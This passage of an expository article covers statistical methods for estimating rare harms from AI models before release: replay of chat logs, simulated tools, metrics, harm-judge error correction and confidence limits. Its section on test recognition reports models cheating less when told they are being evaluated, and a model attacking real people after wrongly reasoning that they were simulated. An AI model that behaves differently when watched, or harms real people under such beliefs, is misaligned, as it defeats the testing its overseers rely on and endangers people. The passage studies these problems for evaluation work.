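Outside researchers usually have no access to such records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a replacement. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use. The average error was roughly threefold, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor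 of 11, which is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old. The replay also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate.

Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of misbehaviour connected with agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) than for the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so the conversations rarely show how a model behaves partway through a long task.

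### Matching the settings, tools and length

The prompts should be realistic, and the rest of the system should match the one people will use. Temperature has an especially large effect on rare outputs. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a dangerous word at a certain point, and otherwise chooses a safe one. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling, so the chance of the dangerous word falls to about one in a million. A map made at the lower temperature would understate this risk a thousandfold but look almost the same everywhere else. Keating and colleagues kept every model at its default settings, as a typical user would, so their maps apply only to those settings.

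The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, also needs to match because it is part of every prompt. Developers revise these instructions after release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. They could not separate the effects of new instructions from those of other changes, such as shifts in what people asked. A map therefore describes a product at a particular time and can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The test should also include filters that block some replies, which is why Sheahan and Carroll included the product's safety systems.

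Tools are harder to reproduce. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. By the time of the test, the files may have changed and the websites may be gone. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to write the response each tool would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

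To test the simulation's realism, the researchers showed another model the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had all of it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the simulation against that same judge, and a different model might detect differences that it missed. Small details can matter, since unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

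A longer task gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. If each step carries an independent one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, a task of 300 steps has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Testing single steps would correctly measure the rate per step, but that rate is about 300 times lower than the risk of the whole task. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using the model internally for a time and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It now advises that tests match real tasks in both distribution and length.

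For ordinary chat, Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation, which leaves out how a new model's first reply can change what the user writes next. But in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt contains a clue that it is a test, even one as simple as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Such a prompt differs from the one the model would receive in use. The resulting error comes from the choice of prompts, so a larger sample of the same prompts does not reduce it.

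Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it treats a task as a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. It treats 90% of test tasks and 5% of real tasks as tests. The misbehaviour rate in testing will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. In use, it will be 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 30%, or about 29%. Running a million more test tasks would only make the 7.5% estimate more precise.

Models can tell most tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with all three of the study's measures of test recognition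 within a factor of 2.6. This is a strong argument for replay, since a model can easily recognise a handwritten prompt as a test.

A model's written output doesn't reliably show whether it can recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a test of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

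Anthropic has therefore looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the report that accompanied the model's release in November 2026, it examined records of automated safety tests with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. A judge scored the model as having internally treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of the records, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct the test results.

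A small experiment on a closely related model suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). These figures cover a single task and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

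Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

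A test can overstate or understate the rate in real use, depending on the model, the task and what the model infers the test is measuring, so no standard correction can convert a test result into that rate. Comparing the two directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did, requires records of real use, which an unreleased model does not have.

Testers also cannot dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would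 harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model could make the same mistake in ordinary use, where GPT-5.2 classifies about one real conversation in 20 as looking like a test.

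## Which measurements can show harm, and which hide it?

A realistic sample of outputs reveals harm only if the measurements separate harmful outputs from the rest. On a map whose axes are length and reading level, a reply that recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine lands next to one that recommends the right dose. The choice of metrics therefore matters as much as the choice of prompts, and research on level generators gives limited guidance on which metrics to choose.

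### Choosing a pair of metrics

*The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) found no established method for justifying one pair of metrics over another. Researchers usually reused linearity and leniency, or plotted every pair they could think of. Even reused metrics were defined differently across studies. Leniency was a score for each type of obstacle in one study and the number of rewards minus the number of enemies in another. *Evaluating the Expressive Range of Super Mario Bros Level Generators* (Schaa and Barriga, 2024) also observed that most studies pick metrics by intuition. Its own linearity scale is the reverse of Smith and Whitehead's, with 1 meaning a very straight level.

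Withington and Tokarchuk proposed scoring each pair from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

- Playable levels should appear all over the map. The researchers divide the map into a 20 × 20 grid, find the average playability of the levels in each cell (how much of a level a game-playing program can complete), and average the results over the grid.
- The two metrics should be unrelated, because otherwise one of them is redundant and much of the map is out of reach. The score is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one metric rises or falls with the other.
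- The pair should reflect the metrics that are not on the map. For each omitted metric, the researchers take its stronger correlation with either plotted metric, then average these values. Without such correlations, levels could be spread widely across the map and still be almost identical in some third respect.

They tested the criteria on 9,015 *Super Mario Bros.* levels, nearly all from nine generators. Nine metrics described a level's layout and nine described how the program played it, which makes 153 possible pairs. Few pairs did well on everything, as these examples show (ranks out of 153 in brackets):

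| Pair of metrics | Playable levels all over the map | Unrelated to each other | Reflect other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to stand, Mario's average height | 0.50 (3) | 0.99 (3) | 0.55 (39) |
| Places to stand, number of jumps | 0.52 (1) | 0.89 (30) | 0.52 (77) |
| Empty tiles, longest jump | 0.06 (153) | 1.00 (1) | 0.58 (17) |
| Empty tiles, number of jumps | 0.12 (133) | 0.47 (106) | 0.61 (1) |

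The first pair had the best average rank. The worst pair combined the number of solid tiles with the number of solid tiles that touch another solid tile, which are nearly the same measurement. Pairs that combined a layout metric with a playing metric made up 81 of the 153 pairs but took 15 of the 20 places in the top-five lists. Withington and Tokarchuk suggest choosing two metrics calculated in different ways, but caution that this result comes from one game and one set of metrics.

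These criteria favour maps that give a good general picture of a generator, but a map for finding harm should concentrate harmful outputs in a few cells, where testers can look for them. A metric that tracks harm is valuable even if it is unrelated to the other metrics. Such a metric would score poorly on the third criterion because it averages over all the omitted metrics equally.

The pair in the table's third row came last on the first criterion because of a single level. That level was so full of enemies that the program bounced from one to the next and stayed in the air for 148 frames, while no other level exceeded 62. Extending the grid to include it squeezed all the other levels into fewer than half of the columns. Withington and Tokarchuk reasonably treat this outlier as a nuisance to handle better next time, but in a safety test the outlier may be the most important output in the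 sample.

### Variety that people do not notice

Metrics can also register variety that people don't see. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) explains that, in Compton's "Oatmeal problem", anyone can pour 10,000 bowls of oatmeal with every oat in a different place, but it is hard to make those differences matter to anybody.

Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, offer an explanation based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a two-line program can print them. The first thousand prime numbers need a longer program. For a generator that turns every input into a different output, Rabii and Cook prove that

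log₂ N ≤ K ≤ L + log₂ N

where N is the number of outputs the generator can make, K is the complexity of its most complex output, and L is the length of its code in bits.

A developer who wants more complex outputs than this upper limit allows can either write more code, which raises L, or add more random choices, which raises N. Writing code that captures new knowledge about what makes a good level or poem is slow, so adding random choices is the quicker option. Ten random yes-or-no choices multiply the number of outputs by 1,024 but raise the limit on complexity by only 10 bits. Rabii and Cook argue that developers often choose this option and end up with a vast number of outputs that look alike. The theorem does not prove that the outputs will look alike, since it concerns the length of programs and not human perception. Screens of random noise, for example, look much the same to people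 despite having very high Kolmogorov complexity.

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary metrics match what people perceive. Withington and Tokarchuk cite one study of Mario levels that found strong correlations between common metrics and players' experience, and another that found much weaker ones. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* adds Compton's distinction between noticing that an output differs from the last one and feeling that it has a character of its own. Counting distinct outputs captures at most whether people would notice a difference.

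The opposite mismatch, where similar wording has very different consequences, is more dangerous. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and most similarity measures would treat them as near-duplicates, but the second could kill someone.

### Scores for a whole distribution

Researchers often summarise a generative model's outputs in a single number instead of a map. The total variation distance, which Keating and colleagues used to compare the keys of generated music, can also compare the whole output distributions P and Q of two models:

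δ(P, Q) = ½ Σᵧ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over every possible output y. It treats all differences in probability alike. If a new model opens 20% of its replies with "Sure" where the old one wrote "Certainly", and is otherwise identical, the distance is 0.2, although nobody is worse off.

Precision and recall split the comparison into two parts. If P is a reference distribution, such as real photographs, and Q is the model's distribution, then precision is the share of the model's outputs that could have come from the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the model could have produced:

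precision = Q(support of P), recall = P(support of Q)

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. In the simplest definitions, precision is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the support of the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that falls within the model's support. A model that draws perfect cats but never dogs has high precision and low recall. A single score could not distinguish this model from one that draws every animal badly, so *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more refined version, a curve showing the trade-off between precision and recall. At the curve's midpoint, both equal 1 − δ(P, Q), where δ is the total variation distance between the real distribution P and the model's distribution Q. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the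 quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) applies the simpler definitions to language models.

The Vendi score needs no reference. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from a measure that ecologists use to count species. A user supplies a rule that rates the similarity of any two outputs, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones. The ratings for n outputs form an n × n matrix. Dividing it by n and finding its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives the score:

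VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If the outputs in a sample fall into completely different kinds, and outputs of the same kind are identical, each nonzero eigenvalue is one kind's share of the sample. A sample of fifty equally common kinds scores 50, and a sample of 10,000 copies of one output scores 1.

These scores mainly reflect common outputs. Suppose model A produces 50 equally common kinds of safe output. Model B is identical except that it moves a probability of 0.0001 from one of them to a harmful output that A never produces. The table takes A as the reference and assumes that B's sample of 10,000 contains exactly one harmful output:

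| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from A | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 50 | 50.03 |
| Expected harmful points on a plot of 10,000 outputs | 0 | 1 |
| Expected harmful outputs in a million daily uses | 0 | 100 |

A hundred people a day would receive a harmful output from a model whose scores had all barely changed. The harm would be even harder to detect in practice than in the table. About 37% of samples of 10,000 would contain no harmful output, and the table is calculated for a harmful output that is nothing like the safe ones. If the harmful output were a dosage error in an otherwise normal reply, the Vendi score would hardly change.

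If two models receive the same prompts and the same judge decides which replies are harmful, their harm rates cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between their joint distributions of prompts and replies. In theory, a developer who knew that this distance was at most one in a billion between a new model and an old, safe one could rely on the old model's record. But nobody can measure such a small distance from samples, and real updates change the distribution by far more than that.

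Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, recognised the problem with rare outputs and created a family of scores with an adjustable order, q:

VS_q = (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare kinds. For model B's sample, order 0.1 gives 50.65 and order 0 gives 51, which counts the harmful kind in full. Order 0 also counts every trivial difference, so 10,000 replies with slightly different wording could score close to 10,000. Pasarkar and Dieng call order 0 uninformative and recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity. At any order, the score leaves out outputs that the sample missed and doesn't distinguish a dangerous reply from a harmless eccentric one.

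Other diversity scores have much the same limitation. Most current ones use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an output's meaning or style, so that similar outputs have similar numbers. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such measures. The most popular is the average distance between pairs of outputs. One harmful output among 10,000 belongs to only 0.02% of the pairs, so it can barely affect this average. The measure also did worse than several others at detecting how many kinds of text a collection contains, how evenly they are represented, and how different they are. Graph entropy did best overall. But in the test for the number of kinds, each kind made up at least 2% of the 10,000 items, so the test doesn't show whether graph entropy can detect much rarer kinds.

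Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple tests with artificial data on six pairs of metrics derived from precision and recall, and every metric failed many of them. No metric passed a test in which real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in all the others, much as a dangerous reply may match a safe one in everything except the dose. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics cannot show whether a model is good in absolute terms, which is what a release decision requires. They also count sensitivity to outliers as a defect, which makes sense if the goal is a stable summary of ordinary outputs. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) proposes a replacement based on the distance from each output to its nearest neighbour in the other set, but it too measures realism and variety rather than harm.

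### The harm judge as a metric

A measurement can reveal harm only if it tests for harm, which is the harm judge's task. The judge is the most important metric for a release decision, and choices in its design can change the result.

One choice is whether to grade severity. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) graded how far a set of unsafe source documents supported a harmful answer, and found that 200 of the 346 gave full support and 146 gave partial support. A yes-or-no judge would have had to count the partial cases as either supporting the answer or not. The same problem arose in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested safety judges on about 35,500 replies to Chinese questions. One judge could label a reply "disputed", so the paper reported that judge's results twice, counting disputed replies first as safe and then as unsafe. Even with grades, a single number cannot show whether a reply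 is harmful because it is false, reveals private information or is dangerous. Withington and colleagues similarly consider a single score for a game level's quality partial at best and misleading at worst.

Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, an AI judge checked whether 6,920 replies matched a known unsafe answer and left the label empty for 5% of them. The researchers counted these as "false", meaning no match. This is reasonable when unsafe answers are common, but if the true rate were one in 100,000, the measured rate would depend mostly on how the blanks were counted.

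If a judge produces a score, someone must set the threshold above which an output is flagged as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.00001, the detection rate is 0.9 and the false alarm rate is 0.001. This judge is very good by current standards. Out of 10 million outputs, it would give roughly these results:

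| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

About 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless, so a developer who treated the flag rate as the harm rate would overestimate harm a hundredfold. Raising the judge's threshold helps only partly. If a higher threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.0001 and the detection rate to 0.6, the judge would flag 60 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones, so 94% of its flags would still be wrong.

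### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of error, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from a simple equation. The flag rate p combines detected harm and false alarms:

p = dR + f(1 − R)

Solving for the harm rate R gives

R = (p − f) / (d − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the correction in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges in general. In the example, p is 0.00100899, so the correction gives R = 0.00000899 / 0.899 = 0.00001, which is the true rate.

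But this calculation uses the exact values of d and f. In practice, researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. If the set contains 1,000 harmless outputs, the judge will raise one false alarm on average. If it raises none, the estimate of f is zero and the corrected harm rate is about 112 times too high. If it raises two, the corrected rate is negative.

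A calibration set large enough to solve the problem would be impractical to label. With 10 million harmless outputs, the judge would raise about 10,000 false alarms, give or take 100. The estimate of f would then be 0.001, with an uncertainty of 0.00001, which is as large as the harm rate. Anyone who labelled 10 million randomly chosen outputs would also find about 100 harmful ones, and could count them without any correction.

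Even knowing f exactly would not be enough. Chance makes the number of false alarms in the test sample vary by about 100 in either direction, which is more than the 90 harmful outputs the judge detected. The correction finds a small difference by subtracting one large, noisy number from another, so it works only when harm is common compared with false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when d − f is small, meaning that the judge hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless outputs. Here d − f is 0.899, which looks excellent, so this usual warning sign would not reveal the problem. The paper also considers a newer method, PPI++, which starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates in the two samples. With a harm rate of one in 100,000, a labelled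 sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no harm, so the method would usually start from zero and adjust it only by noise in the flag rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reports experiments on certifying a model with an imperfect judge, using limits on the failure rate from 1% to 99%. The lowest limit is a thousand times the harm rate in this example.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured an AI judge's errors on 164 pairs of comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is doubtful for harm judges, because *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that an output's style shifts the error rates of open safety judges. A new model with a different style could therefore appear safer or more dangerous than the last one even if its outputs were equally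 harmful.

The judge works better as a filter. People can check the 10,090 flagged outputs, confirm the 90 harmful ones, and divide by the detection rate to account for those the judge missed, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 harmful outputs in 10 million. False alarms make more work for the reviewers but don't distort the estimate, provided the reviewers rarely make mistakes. The detection rate is still a weak point, because measuring it requires a set of harmful outputs that includes the kinds the judge tends to miss.

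### How accurate current judges are

Recent studies compare AI judges with human labels, though usually on samples that contain far more harm than ordinary use. For *SARSteer* (2025), people labelled 500 replies from models that take spoken input. The AI judge missed three of the 186 unsafe replies (1.6%) but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe (13.7%), often because they mentioned a dangerous topic without saying anything dangerous.

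*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, based on 270 replies. Both rates are shares of all 270 replies (10 false positives and 26 false negatives). The paper's other figures imply that about 195 replies were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

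Because the judge missed more replies than it wrongly flagged, the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the models' vulnerability. That was true of a sample in which seven in ten replies were unsafe. With the same error rates in ordinary use, where nearly all replies are safe, the judge would greatly exaggerate the amount of harm.

False alarm rates also vary widely between judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judges on conversations between people and AI companions. On the harmless conversations, their false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%. Three models that were recent at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had rates of 9%, 23% and 26%, respectively.

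Agreement figures can make judges look better than they are. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 95.2% of replies about whether the reply gave useful harmful content. Most replies were safe, however, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

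Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. With a harm rate of one in 100,000, a judge that called everything safe would be right 99.999% of the time and have a kappa of zero. In the same study, a simple search for telltale phrases labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the harm.

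Judges do better when the task is narrow. *RAG-Safety-Bench* gave its judge a summary of the specific unsafe answer to look for, and the judge agreed with two human annotators on 96% and 95% of 100 examples, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.90. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often (97%). But 100 examples are too few to establish a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Even on the 314 safe replies in *SARSteer*'s sample, a judge with a false alarm rate of 1% would have about a 4% chance of raising no false alarms.

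Most of these tests use replies to harmful or sensitive prompts, where safe and unsafe outputs are hard to tell apart. False alarms can be much rarer on ordinary traffic. The judge that Williams and colleagues used flagged extremist content in only about one in every million real replies from one model, so its false alarms were at most that frequent. But a low flag rate doesn't measure how much harm a judge missed, and a judge with a low false alarm rate for extremism may have a high one for medical advice.

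### Harm that appears only across many outputs

Even a perfect judge of single outputs would miss some harms. Suppose a model advises people on what salary to ask for, and it recommends the upper half of the normal range to 60% of men and 50% of women with the same qualifications. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but the difference between the two distributions is harmful. The total variation distance, here 0.1, measures that difference directly. A few hundred replies to each group would probably be enough to detect it, because the effect is common.

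Copying is another example. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the image models whose pictures people most often mistook for real photographs were also the ones that memorised training images and produced near-duplicates of them. A reviewer who saw one picture at a time would give these models the highest ratings. The Vendi score of infinite order, which is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, falls when a single group of similar outputs dominates the sample. It correlated strongly with an existing measure of memorisation and, unlike that measure, can be computed without the training data.

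In other cases the harm builds up over time. "I'm always here for you" may be a kind reply once but encourage unhealthy dependence after six months of daily conversation. *AICompanionBench* found that judges have particular trouble with harm that is implicit or depends on context. Someone could also obtain dangerous instructions by asking for one innocent-looking step in each of ten separate conversations. A map on which each point is a single reply cannot show how often either pattern occurs. To detect them, the judge has to see a whole conversation or everything one user has received, and the developer has to estimate a rate per conversation or per user.

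## How low a harm rate can ordinary sampling establish?

Suppose a developer draws prompts from a realistic distribution, has a judge that makes no mistakes, and finds no harmful output in 10,000 replies. The harm rate could still be well above zero. A model that produces one harmful output in 20,000 replies would pass this test about 61% of the time, and at a million replies a day it would produce about 50 harmful ones.

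### What a clean test rules out

If the harm rate is R and the samples are independent, the chance that n samples contain no harmful output is (1 − R)ⁿ. This chance falls as R rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, so R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small R, ln(1 − R) is close to −R, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

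| Clean samples | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Harmful outputs a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in 34 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | one in 334 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | one in 3,300 | 300 |
| 100,000 | one in 33,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | one in 334,000 | 3 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1 |

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise multiplies measured failure rates by the number of uses, and it repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. Incoherent replies make up 6.1% of one model's output and count as failures only under the broadest definition.

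Stricter goals soon become unreachable. For a model used a million times a day to have a 99% chance of a year without harm, its harm rate must be no higher than one in 36 billion uses. To establish that rate, a developer would need about 110 billion samples with no harmful output, equal to 300 years of use.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no harmful outputs. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule of three to some side effects that appear only after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make them look more common than they are. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the true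 rate is one in a million.

A test that allows no harmful outputs also fails many acceptable models. A model whose true rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 3 million samples. For a model to have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 28 million, far below the rate the test is meant to establish.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ordinary safety tests are about a thousand times too small for rare categories of harm. It argues that they still have value because they can support claims about common harms. For example, 520 samples with no harmful outputs give an upper limit of about 0.6% on the harm rate.

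All these figures assume a perfect judge. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "zero events" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. If a harm judge with detection rate d flags nothing, the limit rises to about 3/(dn), so a judge that detects 60% of harm gives a limit of 5/n instead of 3/n. The detection rate is also uncertain, and *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds that uncertainty with the same kind of calculation. A judge that catches all of 300 known harmful examples might still miss up to 1% of similar ones.

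### When the test finds some harm

If a test finds k harmful outputs among n samples, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its lower end, L, is the rate at which k or more harmful outputs would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, U, is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from k to n

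Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. For 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues give the same example in a footnote but misprint the upper end as 0.00018. With a million uses a day, the interval means 480 to 1,840 harmful outputs a day.

The relative precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many harmful outputs the test finds. If a test finds 100 in 100,000 samples, the observed rate is 0.001 and the confidence interval runs from 0.0008 to 0.0012. A smaller sample with the same observed rate would give a wider interval. To measure a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision, a tester would need about 100 million samples, which would be expected to contain about 100 harmful outputs.

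If a test of n samples finds no harmful outputs, the two-sided 95% interval for the harm rate runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This upper limit is higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three allows 5% on one side. Papers use both, so a reader comparing two limits needs to check which kind each one is.

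Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that the interval jumps whenever a harmful output appears. With one harmful output, the one-sided limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer who planned 3 million samples and found one harmful output would have needed about 4.7 million to support the same claim. The developer could not fairly keep sampling until the limit was low enough, because each extra check gives an unsafe model another chance to pass.

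### Why 10,000 samples can count as 200

The formulas assume independent samples, but testers often send each prompt many times, and replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times.

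The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. It is the variance of prompt risk across prompts divided by R(1 − R), the variance of a single yes-or-no result. It is 0 if every prompt has the same risk and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces harm. For N samples with m outputs per prompt, the effective number of independent samples is

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 100 prompts, 100 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same prompt, the effective sample size is 10,000 / 50.5, or about 200. If the test finds no harmful outputs, the upper limit on the harm rate is then 1.5%, fifty times the 0.03% that 10,000 independent samples would give.

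To see why, suppose a small share of prompts produce harm half the time and all others never do, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. A hundred outputs per prompt would almost certainly expose any bad prompt in the test, so the only real uncertainty is whether the test included one. If it used 100 prompts and none produced harm, up to 3% of all prompts could still be bad. Since bad prompts produce harm half the time, the harm rate could be as high as 1.5%, which agrees with the formula.

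More outputs from the same prompts would barely help. Even with a million outputs each, the 100 prompts would count as only 200 independent samples. A developer who wants the overall harm rate should spread the samples over as many prompts as possible, ideally with one output each. The prompts also need to be drawn independently, so 10,000 rewordings of 50 requests would not count as 10,000 independent prompts. A test that finds no harmful outputs cannot be used to estimate the correlation between outputs from the same prompt, so the developer has to assume a value or take one from other tests.

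Repeating a prompt makes sense for estimating that prompt's own risk. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) took 20 replies to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single reply disagreed with the majority for about 7.5% of prompts. It recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is enough to classify most prompts by their usual result. However, three harmless replies give an upper limit of 63% on a prompt's risk.

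### Ten thousand replies to one request

Angell and colleagues tested how much harmful behavior evaluators can miss when they check only one reply per request. They used 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without adding jailbreaks. Each of five open models answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted replies scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

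| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to five requests, fewer than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful replies to about 232, more than Qwen2.5-7B. A developer choosing the safer model from a few replies would have picked the one that failed on more requests when sampled repeatedly.

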